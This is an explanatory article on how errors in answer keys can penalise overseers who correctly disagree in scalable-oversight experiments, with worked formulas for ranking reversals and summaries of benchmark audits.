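# When overseers are marked wrong for correctly disagreeing with a flawed answer key

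## How can an overseer who is right be counted as wrong?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more, or can do more, than they do. Researchers propose protocols, such as a debate between two models or an open chat with one, and run experiments to test whether an overseer, the person or model whose judgments they score, judges better with a protocol than alone. They usually score the overseer against an answer key, which experts have usually written or checked. The overseer's measured accuracy is the share of questions on which the overseer agrees with the key. The experimenters want to know the overseer's true accuracy, the share of questions on which the overseer is right, and the two are sure to match only when the key contains no mistakes.

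Examiners ran into this problem decades ago. Futility Closet (2009), a trivia blog, reprints a geometry question that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) set in October 1980 for the Preliminary Scholastic Aptitude Test, which it ran for American high-school students. One pyramid has four triangular faces, and another has a square base and four triangular sides. All the triangles are equilateral and the same size. If a triangular face of one pyramid is placed exactly onto a triangular face of the other, how many exposed faces does the new solid have? The options ran from five to nine, and the answer key listed seven, because the pyramids have nine faces in total and two are hidden where they meet.

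Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, had answered five. According to Time's *Education* page, he learned that he had 48 of the 50 mathematics questions right, was not satisfied, and built a model to prove his case. The model was correct. If two of the square pyramids stand side by side on a table with their bases sharing an edge, the gap between them has four corners (the two peaks and the two ends of the shared edge). Each corner is exactly one side-length from the other three, so the small pyramid fills the gap and its outer faces lie flush with the slopes next to them. Two pairs of faces therefore merge into single flat surfaces, leaving five faces instead of seven.

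ETS accepted the test-taker's argument, which had brought the error to light. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reports that ETS raised the scores of 250,000 of the 830,000 test-takers, at a cost of $110,000. According to *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, a page on the personal site Math Lair, the question had already appeared on an SAT in 1979, apparently without a successful challenge. In *Pyramid Power*, an ETS research report, Wainer (1981) reviewed almost 830,000 responses and concluded that even a detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue to the error.

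The pyramid question was a miskeyed item, meaning a question whose recorded answer is wrong. Lowen's answer of five was a correct dissent, meaning a right answer that is scored as an error because the item is miskeyed.

### Why oversight experiments need known answers

Oversight researchers most want to learn to supervise systems whose answers nobody can check. But an experiment cannot show whether a protocol led the overseer to the truth if nobody can check the answer. Researchers therefore use questions that somebody can answer and withhold the answers from the overseer.

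Ajeya Cotra called one version of this arrangement sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She proposed taking a model that is better at some task than one group of people and worse than another, then working out how to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. Her running example was health advice. GPT-3, a language model of the time, was trained on a great deal of medical text and seemed able to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it did not reliably do so. She asked whether people without medical training could get it to.

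Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the proposal as an experiment with three roles. The non-expert participants are the overseers. They understand the task and mean well, but lack some skill or knowledge that it requires. The model has most of what they lack, but they cannot take its answers on trust. The experts have all the skill and knowledge required. They give no help while the non-experts work, and evaluate the result at the end of each cycle. Bowman and colleagues call this evaluation "an upper bound on the quality of supervision signal we can provide". In their own trial, they replaced the experts with an answer key, scoring participants against the recorded answers of two existing question sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams,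 and QuALITY consists of reading-comprehension questions on long stories.

### What the design assumes about the experts

To start a sandwiching experiment, you only need experts who are better than the overseer overall. But scoring the overseer by agreement with those experts is accurate only if they are right on every question where the overseer disagrees. Suppose a panel of experts is right 95% of the time and an overseer 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the overseer will be right and the panel wrong on 4% of the questions (80% of the panel's 5%), and the overseer will lose a point on each.

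The experts and the key are not quite the same thing either. Bowman and colleagues list published estimates of how well experts would score on their two question sets: 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY. Even the top layer of the sandwich, in other words, would disagree with its own key on up to a tenth of the items, and the figures do not reveal which side is at fault. (The MMLU number is a hypothesis about what a committee of experts would score, so it can't bear much weight.)

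It is much easier to spot an overseer who outperforms the model than one who outperforms the answer key. In each of their two groups of five, Bowman and colleagues found one participant who beat the model's best result without any help. They excluded both from the results because the design calls for overseers who lack something the model can supply. But an overseer who correctly disagrees with the key gets the same score as one who has made a mistake.

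How much this matters depends on the set-up. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used judges who could not read the story being debated, and QuALITY questions that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered as the key did. A judge who sees a few excerpts will seldom have good grounds to overrule several people who read the whole story. The assumption that the key is right looks much weaker when the overseer works with a strong model on specialist material for which one or two experts wrote the key.

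Expert answers also become a weaker standard as models improve. A protocol is meant to combine the overseer's judgment with the model's knowledge, and a good enough protocol will eventually produce better answers than the experts did. Cotra discussed a version of this problem in an appendix, asking how anyone could verify success once a model beat all humans at a task and no better-informed reference remained. She tentatively answered that techniques that had worked for people at several levels of ability had a good chance of continuing to work a little above the highest. She may well be right about the techniques, but the scoring problem remains, because an experiment that rewards the overseer for reproducing expert judgments cannot give credit for improving on them.

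Some fields may already have reached this point. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks and found that most of the apparent model errors they examined came from faulty questions, keys or grading. For four of the six benchmarks, they looked only at questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by a leading model, so the finding applies to the model's apparent failures, not to its answers in general.

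The assumption is still in use. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, describe the expert in the sandwich as "an approximate upper bound". The assumption is fairly safe in their experiment. They had language models write requirements documents for real websites and stipulated that each document was what the simulated user wanted. A key that is true by stipulation cannot be wrong in the way the pyramid key was, though the language model that did most of the marking could still misapply it. Few questions about medicine, physics or law allow that kind of stipulation.

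### The four possible outcomes

On a question with two options, one right and one wrong, the overseer and the answer key can each be right or wrong. Measured accuracy depends only on whether the two agree.

Three quantities determine how often each combination occurs: the share of items that are miskeyed (e), the overseer's accuracy on soundly keyed items (s), and their accuracy on miskeyed items (r). The last column of the table shows a test of 100 items, using made-up values of 10% for e, 80% for s and 60% for r.

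| Overseer | Key | Do they agree? | Scored as | Correctly scored? | Items out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Success | Yes | 72 |
| Wrong | Right | No | Error | Yes | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | No | Error | No (correct dissent) | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Success | No (shared mistake) | 4 |

This overseer is right on 78 questions, the 72 plus the 6 correct dissents, but is scored as right on 76, the 72 plus the 4 shared mistakes. With two options, every miskeyed item is miscounted whatever the overseer answers, and r affects only the direction of the error. Replacing a shared mistake with a correct dissent raises true accuracy by a point and lowers measured accuracy by a point, so a better protocol can rank below a worse one.

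The small gap between 78 and 76 is a little deceptive because it hides ten scoring errors. Something similar happened in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of wrong labels in image-recognition benchmarks. When the researchers corrected the labels on a set of difficult images, the score of the best of 103 models rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The correction turned 26% of the model's original errors into successes, and it turned 13% of its original successes into errors because the model had named things that were not in the picture. These changes added about nine points and removed about eight, so the old labels had miscounted more than one image in six. The real change may be larger, since the researchers' label checks missed about a third of the wrong labels that their annotator found. A small change in the average after a correction is therefore poor evidence that the original key was sound.

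Shared mistakes are the harder of the two miscounts to find because, unlike correct dissents, they leave no disagreement for anyone to look into. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 records, all from a dataset of arguments about the minimum wage, on which the best language models had disagreed with the human annotators. A significant portion of the supposed model errors turned out to be the annotators' errors, although most were still the models'. The researchers warned against reading too much into this, because nobody had checked the records on which models and annotators agreed, and any shared mistakes there would be further model errors. They also found a few cases that the table above doesn't cover, in which the overseer and the key are both wrong but disagree. This can happen when there are three or more options, and the overseer is then correctly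 marked wrong.

There is no reason to expect r to equal s. Whatever misled the experts may also mislead the overseer, which would make r low. On the pyramid question, ETS raised the scores of about three test-takers in ten. If those were the students who had answered five, r for that item was about 0.3. Blind guessing among five options would produce 0.2, and some of the 0.3 was presumably guessing too. A protocol could also raise r, for instance if a model mentions the consideration that the experts overlooked.

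When the options for a miskeyed item don't include the correct answer, r is zero however good the overseer is. Education Week (1982) reported an SAT question about how many turns a small circle makes as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its circumference. The intended answer was three, which would be correct if the small circle rolled along a straight line as long as the larger circumference. Going around the circle adds one more turn, so the correct answer is four. Four was not among the options, so a student who worked the problem out correctly had no way to give that answer.

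### Miskeyed, ambiguous and misjudged items

An overseer who disagrees with the key has often misjudged the item, so disagreement alone does not show that the key is wrong. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem about sodium light passing through two slits, in which GPT-5.6-Sol, the model under audit, used a wavelength that the question explicitly rules out in all four attempts. The question was clear and the key was right, so the model was correctly marked wrong.

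Other items have no single right answer. One question in the same audit asks for the lowest energy of a standard physical model of interacting spins but doesn't give the energy formula. The formula can be written using either of two conventions, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. If an overseer uses one convention and the key's author had the other in mind, their answers will differ even though neither has made a mistake. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, calls such cases "ambiguous items with no defensible single key" and separates them from errors that come from mechanical labeling rules or older datasets.

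Miskeyed and ambiguous items also need different remedies. Changing the recorded answer fixes a miskeyed item. An ambiguous item has to be rewritten or removed. The auditor of the spin problem, for example, added the missing formula to the question. Until an ambiguous item is rewritten, the four-outcome table does not apply to it, because "the overseer is right" has no definite meaning. For the same reason, e covers only miskeyed items.

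In practice the line can be hard to draw because almost every question leaves something unsaid. Ansari and colleagues treat a missing assumption as a fault in the question when the intended answer depends on it and a reader could not unambiguously infer it from the text. Specialists will sometimes disagree about what a reader could infer. After ETS had accepted five as an answer to the pyramid question, for example, Lawrence Denenberg, a doctoral student at Harvard, pointed out that the small pyramid could also go inside the large one, which gives eight faces. The Harvard Crimson reported that an ETS spokesman conceded this answer was correct but refused to give credit for it, saying the test was for the general student and not for mathematicians. Another official admitted that nothing in the question told students to treat the shapes as solid. The item was miskeyed, because the keyed answer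 of seven fits neither reading, and it was arguably ambiguous as well.

A model can also be marked wrong when its answer agrees with the key, which can look like a correct dissent. One problem in the physics audit is to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P, with a fourth ball resting on top. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key had (√6/18)P. These are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows, but the automatic grader compared the written expressions and gave no credit. Correcting the key would not help, because the fault is in the grader.

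### When the key is a list of flaws

Some oversight experiments ask the overseer to find the errors in a piece of work instead of choosing between answers. The key is then a list of errors that experts have marked. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built five such datasets in *FindTheFlaws*, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. They wanted lists of errors because an experiment that records only whether the overseer accepted or rejected a solution gives full credit to an overseer who rejects a flawed solution for a bad reason. Such an experiment can't show whether the protocol helped to locate the real problem.

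A list of flaws can also be incomplete. Suppose the experts marked an arithmetic slip in the sixth step of a solution, and the overseer reports both the slip and an unjustified assumption in the third step. If the assumption really is a flaw, the second report is a correct dissent, but a scorer using the list will count it as a false alarm. If the experts marked the whole solution as sound, an overseer who rejects it because of a flaw they missed will also be marked wrong on the verdict. Each step the experts left unmarked counts as an answer of "no flaw here", so e must include every step where that answer is mistaken. Counting those steps requires going through the solutions again.

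Such omissions may be common. Recchia and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people without them. If unaided readers miss that much in a summary, unaided experts probably miss something in a long medical or mathematical argument, although an expert working carefully in their own field may do much better. *FindTheFlaws* reduces this problem somewhat by concentrating on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong. The existence of a flaw in those solutions is harder to dispute, so disagreements will mostly be about where it is and whether it is the only one.

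## When does a better oversight protocol score below a worse one?

A faulty key can reverse the ranking of two protocols only if one correctly disagrees with the key more often than the other. If both lose the same number of points to miskeyed items, the better one still scores higher. For questions with two options, simple algebra shows how many more correct disagreements a reversal requires.

### The condition for a reversal

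As before, e is the share of items that are miskeyed, and s and r are the overseer's accuracy on soundly keyed and on miskeyed items. Therefore:

true accuracy = (1 − e)s + er

Measured accuracy differs only on the miskeyed items, where the overseer earns the point by choosing the wrong option, at a rate of 1 − r:

measured accuracy = (1 − e)s + e(1 − r)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives e(2r − 1), the amount by which the key understates the overseer's accuracy. This is positive if the overseer is right on more than half of the miskeyed items and negative, meaning the measured score is too high, if the overseer is right on fewer than half. Its magnitude is at most e.

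Now compare two protocols, A and B. Let Δs be the accuracy of A's overseer minus that of B's on soundly keyed items, and let Δr be the same difference on miskeyed items. A's lead over B is then:

true lead = (1 − e)Δs + eΔr

measured lead = (1 − e)Δs − eΔr

The two lines differ only in the sign of the last term, because an extra correct dissent adds to true accuracy and subtracts from the measured score. A is truly better but scores lower exactly when:

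eΔr > (1 − e)|Δs|

In words, A's advantage on the miskeyed items, weighted by their share of the test, has to exceed the size of the difference between the protocols on the soundly keyed items, weighted by those items' share. The vertical bars mean it doesn't matter which protocol is ahead on the soundly keyed items.

This condition is hard to meet when the key is good. If 1% of items are miskeyed, the difference between the protocols on those items has to be more than 99 times their difference on the sound ones. At 5% the factor is 19, and at 20% it is 4. So a reversal requires either a poor key or two protocols that score nearly the same on the sound items.

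The formulas also give a quick check on published results. The true and measured leads differ by 2eΔr, and Δr cannot exceed 1, so a protocol that leads by more than 2e on the key is truly better on those questions, leaving sampling error aside. For example, if 3% of the questions are miskeyed, a measured lead of more than six percentage points is enough to show that the leading protocol is better.

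### A worked example

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 8% of a test's items. Under protocol A, the overseer is right on 90% of the correctly keyed items and 80% of the miskeyed ones. Under protocol B, the figures are 91% and 30%. The table shows the results for a test of 1,000 items, using these invented numbers.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on soundly keyed items (out of 920) | 828 | 837 |
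| Right on miskeyed items (correct dissents, out of 80) | 64 | 24 |
| Wrong on miskeyed items (shared mistakes, out of 80) | 16 | 56 |
| True accuracy | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| Measured accuracy | 84.4% | 89.3% |

B's one-point advantage on the sound items is worth 0.9 points over the whole test, and A's 50-point advantage on the miskeyed items is worth 4. A is therefore about three points better than B, but it scores about five points worse. An experimenter who trusted the key would discard the better protocol.

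The reversal can also happen with a more accurate key than this. With the same values of s and r, B scores higher whatever percentage of the items is miskeyed, but A is truly better once that percentage reaches about 2%. The reversal can also depend on very few questions, such as the eight miskeyed items in a test of 100.

### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose instead that each overseer is as accurate on miskeyed items as on sound ones, so r = s. Measured accuracy is then (1 − e)s + e(1 − s), which simplifies to e + (1 − 2e)s. If fewer than half of the items are miskeyed, 1 − 2e is positive, so the overseer with the higher s always gets the higher score. The faulty key only shrinks the gap between overseers. With 8% of items miskeyed, a true lead of ten points shows up as 8.4 points, which makes it harder to detect.

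If random clerical slips put the wrong letter in the answer key for one question in twelve, neither protocol should be particularly likely to repeat those errors.

A reversal requires the overseer's mistakes to coincide with the experts' more under one protocol than under the other. Because Δr has to be larger than |Δs|, B's accuracy must fall further than A's between the sound items and the miskeyed ones (or rise less). The most likely reason is that B leads its overseer into the mistakes that the experts made. This could happen if the model assisting the overseer learned from the same textbooks as the experts, or if B presents only the standard argument for an answer while A also raises an objection. Protocols that raise considerations the experts overlooked, the kind researchers most want, are therefore at the greatest risk of scoring below a worse one.

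### More than two options

With three or more options, an overseer who gets a miskeyed item wrong may still not choose the keyed answer. Let q be the share of miskeyed items on which the overseer chooses the keyed answer. Measured accuracy is then (1 − e)s + eq, which understates the overseer's true accuracy by e(r − q). With two options, q equals 1 − r, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

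A more accurate overseer can score below a less accurate one even when each is equally accurate on miskeyed and correctly keyed items, if their wrong answers to miskeyed items match the key at different rates. For example, on a test with 8% of items miskeyed, overseer A might be right on 81% of each kind of item and overseer B on 80%. If B's wrong answers to miskeyed items always match the key and A's never do, A scores 74.5% and B scores 75.2%.

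A reversal also no longer requires shared mistakes. Suppose that neither overseer in the worked example ever gave the keyed answer to a miskeyed item. A would score 82.8% and B 83.7%, because A would get no credit for its many correct dissents and B does slightly better on sound items. The check against 2e still works, since r − q also lies between −1 and 1.

### Scores that reward confidence

In some experiments, the judge gives a probability instead of a choice. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the keyed answer, minus a small penalty for every extra round of debate. Without that penalty, the best possible score is zero. A judge who puts 95% on the right answer gets log₂(0.95), or −0.07, when the key is right. When the key is wrong, the same judge has put only 5% on the keyed answer and gets log₂(0.05), or −4.32. A judge who splits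 the probability evenly gets log₂(0.5), or −1, whether the key is right or wrong.

So the well-informed judge gains 0.93 on the undecided judge for each correctly keyed item and loses 3.32 for each miskeyed one. It takes between three and four correctly keyed items to offset one miskeyed item, and nearly six if the judge is 99% sure. When only accuracy counts, one correctly keyed item offsets one miskeyed item.

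A logarithmic score can even give different scores to overseers who choose exactly the same answers. Suppose two judges both favor the truth on every miskeyed item, one with 95% confidence and the other with 60%. Their accuracy is identical, but the surer judge scores log₂(0.05) on those items and the other scores log₂(0.4), which is three points higher. If 8% of items are miskeyed, the difference averages 0.24 per question over the whole test. For comparison, Michael and colleagues found a difference of 0.35 between the average scores for debate and consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who may be arguing for the wrong answer.

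Statisticians like logarithmic scores because judges get the highest expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. When a flawed key decides the score, however, the probability to report is that the key lists an answer, not that the answer is true. To maximize their expected score, a judge who is 95% sure of an answer, and who thinks that 8% of keyed answers are wrong, should report about 88%. A judge who suspects that the question writer made a particular mistake should put more probability on the answer that mistake would produce.

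Michael and colleagues asked judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and acknowledged that this could involve guessing what kinds of mistakes the writer might have made. They paid judges by the hour regardless of score, so the incentive to score well was a place on a leaderboard. That is probably a weaker incentive than money, but it still rewards judges for agreeing with the answer key.

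### Feedback from the key

An overseer can learn from feedback what a key's mistakes look like, and so learn to anticipate them. Michael and colleagues showed participants the keyed answer after every debate so that judges could adjust their strategy when they made mistakes. This is useful practice when the key is right, but a judge who reasoned correctly learns from a wrong key that such reasoning loses points.

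Suppose feedback lowers overseer A's r in the worked example from 80% to 30% and leaves s unchanged. Measured accuracy rises from 84.4% to 88.4%, so the experimenters would see an improvement even though true accuracy falls from 89.2% to 85.2%.

Overseers can learn only systematic mistakes in this way, because nothing in a question predicts a random slip. Human judges may also see too few mistakes to learn much. Someone who judges 30 questions from a key with 8% of items miskeyed will see about two or three mistakes, while a model trained on thousands of keyed answers has far more opportunity to learn from them.

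*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weak judge produce better reward labels than consultancy or looking at the answer alone. Developers use these judgments to train a model. If they chose a protocol for producing the labels by its agreement with a faulty key, the stronger model might also learn the experts' mistakes.

### Rankings that changed when the labels did

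Early evidence that correcting labels can change how systems rank came from image recognition. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and asked crowd workers to check them. For 1,428 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's test set, most of the workers who checked the image agreed on a different label. The researchers then ranked 34 image classifiers on those photographs alone. ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last under the original labels to first under the corrected ones, while NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th.

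NASNet repeated the wrong original label on 19.6% of these photographs and found the corrected label on 66%. ResNet-18 repeated the wrong label on 6.5% and found the corrected one on 82%. NASNet, the apparently better system, thus shared more of the annotators' mistakes, as the reversal condition requires.

However, the 1,428 photographs, which exclude those the workers could not agree on a label for, were only 2.9% of the test. Correcting the labels left the ranking over the whole test largely unchanged. A 13-point difference in how often two systems repeat a wrong label shifts their measured gap by only 0.4 points when it applies to 2.9% of the items. Northcutt and colleagues had to simulate a test with about 9% wrong labels, by removing correctly labeled photographs, before ResNet-18 was truly better than even the larger ResNet-50. Their similar finding for CIFAR-10, another set of images,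 is based on 18 pictures.

ResNet-18's rise to first place also calls for caution because the predictions used to flag labels and suggest replacements came from ResNet-50, which may have favored a network of the same family. All of these systems are also image classifiers, not overseers working under a protocol. *Hard or Mislabeled?* more recently corrected labels on difficult images, and the top ten models moved by at most two places.

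Rankings can change much more when the key is worse. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, studied systems that turn plain-English questions into SQL database queries. They sampled 100 examples from BIRD, a widely used test, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on both the original and corrected versions. One system, CHESS, rose from seventh place with 62% to joint first with 81%, and the previous leader fell to seventh. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means an identical order.

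In two of these examples, the annotators' query in the answer key counted duplicate records instead of counting each distinct entry once. CHESS correctly removed the duplicates and was marked wrong on both questions. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, made the same mistake as the annotators and was marked correct on both.

Not all of the change came from such cases. Jin and colleagues also reworded 19 of the questions, so the systems had a clearer task the second time. Of the 26 examples on which CHESS went from wrong to right, only 12 had a change to the answer key's query and nothing else. Results from a sample of 100 also depend a good deal on chance.

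*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports a cleaner test, because the researchers corrected the scores without running the agents again. They replayed the recorded actions of four AI agents on 30 tasks and rechecked the results. The correction changed which agents were in the leading group but did not produce a clear winner.

A second set of questions may not expose a false ranking if both sets contain the same kinds of mistakes. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of BIRD's development set, the part with public answers, contains errors. It also reports that the rankings on this set and on BIRD's hidden test set agreed more often than expected, even for pairs of systems whose scores were too close to separate statistically. The same systems may gain points on both sets by repeating the same mistakes, but outsiders can't check this while the test answers remain hidden.

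### Models acting as judges

In the studies closest to an oversight experiment, models choose between two verdicts. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on whether a text was factually consistent with its source. A group of language models first labeled 640 items. Two of the researchers then re-judged every item on which the group disagreed with the original label, without seeing either verdict. They changed about 13% of the labels.

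DeBERTa-v3, a small model the researchers had trained on other items from the same datasets, beat GPT-4 by 76% to 73% under the original labels, but GPT-4 won by 83% to 73% under the revised ones. Applying the formula e(2r − 1) to these rounded figures implies that GPT-4 was right on roughly 90% of the miskeyed items and DeBERTa-v3 on roughly 40%. The same arithmetic suggests GPT-4 was also somewhat better on the correctly keyed items, so a system can be more accurate on both kinds of item and still score lower under the original labels.

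Training on a faulty key is a plausible cause. When Nahum and colleagues removed or flipped the training labels that the language models most confidently rejected, the resulting models scored up to 4% higher on the corrected test. Doing the same to randomly chosen labels did not help. But a second version of DeBERTa-v3, which had already learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was trained on the same faulty labels and scored 87% by both sets of test labels. A model trained on a faulty key evidently does not have to reproduce all of its mistakes. The size of GPT-4's gain is also uncertain, because the researchers chose which labels to review based on disagreements from a group that included GPT-4.

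Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found a smaller change among models that judge whether a document supports a statement. They corrected 117 of 1,749 labels and removed 159 ambiguous items. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second place to fifth of nine. But it had scored highest on the ambiguous items, so removing them may explain much of the fall.

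### Has an oversight comparison reversed?

Apparently, no published study has shown that correcting the answer key reverses a comparison of oversight protocols. The cases above show that systems can differ enough on miskeyed items to swap ranks, but not that debate, consultancy or any other protocol creates such differences. Testing this would require correcting the key and rescoring both protocols.

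For some results, a reversal is unlikely. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges agreed with the key 84% of the time in debates between people and 74% of the time in consultancies with people. The debaters later rated about 3% of the keyed answers as incorrect, an error rate that could reverse a lead of at most six percentage points. They rated another 10% as ambiguous or arguable. Even if half of those were also miskeyed, making 8% in all, consultancy would be truly better only if its judges' accuracy on miskeyed items were over 60 points higher than the debate judges'. That is hard to believe, because in a debate somebody always argues for the answer that the key rejects.

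Smaller differences are less reliable. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts in the same experiment, judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. Errors in the answer key on 3% of the items could be enough to determine which protocol scored higher. So could chance, since the two conditions had only 163 sessions combined.

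## When an overseer disagrees with the key, how often is the key at fault?

When an overseer and the key disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that it is the key depends on the share of miskeyed items (e) and the overseer's accuracy on sound (s) and miskeyed (r) ones. With two options, there are two ways to disagree. The overseer may be right about a miskeyed item, which happens on a share er of the test, or wrong about a soundly keyed item, which happens on a share (1 − e)(1 − s). Therefore:

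chance that the key is wrong, given a dissent = er / (er + (1 − e)(1 − s))

As an overseer gets more accurate, the key is at fault in a larger share of its recorded errors. In the worked example, protocol A had an e of 8%, an s of 90% and an r of 80%. On 1,000 items, its overseer correctly dissented 64 times and made 92 mistakes on soundly keyed items, so the key was at fault in 64 of 156 disagreements, or 41%. If s rose to 98%, the overseer would make only about 18 such mistakes, and the key would be at fault in 78% of disagreements.

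The table gives the chance for other values, keeping r at 80%.

| Share of items miskeyed (e) | s = 80% | s = 90% | s = 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 7% | 29% |
| 3% | 11% | 20% | 55% |
| 8% | 26% | 41% | 78% |
| 20% | 50% | 67% | 91% |

When the key is good and the overseer is mediocre, it is sensible to presume that the overseer is wrong. The key is more likely to be at fault only when the overseer's error rate on correctly keyed items is below er/(1 − e), which is about 7% in the example.

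A disagreement is also weaker evidence against the key when the overseer tends to share the experts' mistakes. Protocol B was scored against the same key, with an r of only 30%. Its overseer correctly disagreed with the key 24 times and made 83 mistakes on sound items, so the key was at fault in 22% of the disagreements.

With three or more options, the overseer and the key can disagree and both be wrong. If q is again the share of miskeyed items on which the overseer chooses the keyed answer, the chance that the key is wrong when they disagree is e(1 − q) / (e(1 − q) + (1 − e)(1 − s)). The chance that the overseer is right is smaller, because the numerator is er and the denominator is the same.

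Experimenters can't know e, s or r until somebody checks the key. Audits of AI benchmarks give some idea of the values, but their results depend heavily on which items the auditors looked at.

### Audits of whole tests

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organization. When it released the set, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatally ambiguous statement or a mistake in the answer key or the script that checks answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 11, 2026. Epoch AI believed most of these flags were valid, but planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

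A month later Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and 5 removals among the 300 problems in the three lower tiers, and 12 corrections and 7 removals among the 50 in the hardest tier. Faults were about as common in the lower tiers as in the hardest one.

The review covered the whole test, so the 42% figure is not extrapolated from a selected part of it. But it is not a value of e, because the changelog does not separate wrong answers from ambiguous statements, and some of the corrected errors may not have been fatal. Even so, the figure is six times the original estimate, although specialists had already vetted the problems.

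The scores suggest that models had lost points because of many of the faults. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, relays Epoch AI's remark that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed similar. It reports that GPT-5.5 scored roughly 35% on the hardest tier before the update and 72.5% after it. That is a gain of about 13 problems, but Epoch AI corrected only 12 in that tier, so part of the gain must come from a better run.

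A Stanford-led team (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) found a comparable error rate in MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to compute medical risk scores from patient notes. For *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, the team rechecked all 1,047 test items. To produce the original labels, GPT-4 had extracted the relevant facts from each note and a script had combined them. In one case GPT-4 seems to have mistaken a hemoglobin reading for albumin. In another, the script for a coma scale counted the same feature twice.

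The researchers checked the labels in two ways. They first gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, each note with its label and the working behind it, five times over. At least four of the five runs flagged a clinically significant error in 26.6% of the items. They then had the same model compute every score from scratch without seeing the label, which produced a stable answer for 887 items. On 220 of them the new answer differed from the label by more than 5%, and the model marked another 66 as unanswerable from the note. Together these make up 27.3% of the test. The two methods agree closely, but repeated runs of one model can all misapply a scoring rule in the same way, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

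Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the disputed items, in most cases without seeing either label. They agreed with the new label on 37 items and with the original on 10. The key was wrong in 80% of these disputes, but the new label was right in only 74%, because neither was right on at least three items.

The 80% probably does not hold for all 286 disputed items, because the researchers drew the 50 from those where the labels differed most. If it did, the key would be wrong on about 229 items, or 22% of the test, plus any errors among the 160 items without a stable answer. Only one physician reviewed each of the 50, and that physician could also have made a mistake.

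Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 items under the original labels, and Ye and colleagues estimate that these labels understate such models' accuracy by 16 to 23 points. However, most of the replacement labels came from Gemini, and other models may share some of its misreadings. The physicians' answers are a cleaner test of how the original labels affect training. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 items that physicians answered, the first copy averaged 38% and the second 52%.

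MedCalc-Bench is weak evidence about keys that experts write by hand, because GPT-4 did much of the labeling. It is more relevant to oversight experiments that use an older model's answers to grade a newer model.

### Audits that start from failures

Checking every item in a benchmark takes a lot of work, so auditors often start with the items that models get wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one such audit. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. These tests serve as the answer key, so a correct dissent is a working solution that the tests reject.

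OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced details of the solution that the problem did not require. For example, one set of tests tries to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The remaining 7 had other faults.

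The 82 faulty problems had all passed expert review. When OpenAI helped create the test in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to filter out faults like these, and 500 passed.

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. This audit began more broadly, with an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as potentially broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its earlier advice to use SWE-bench Pro.

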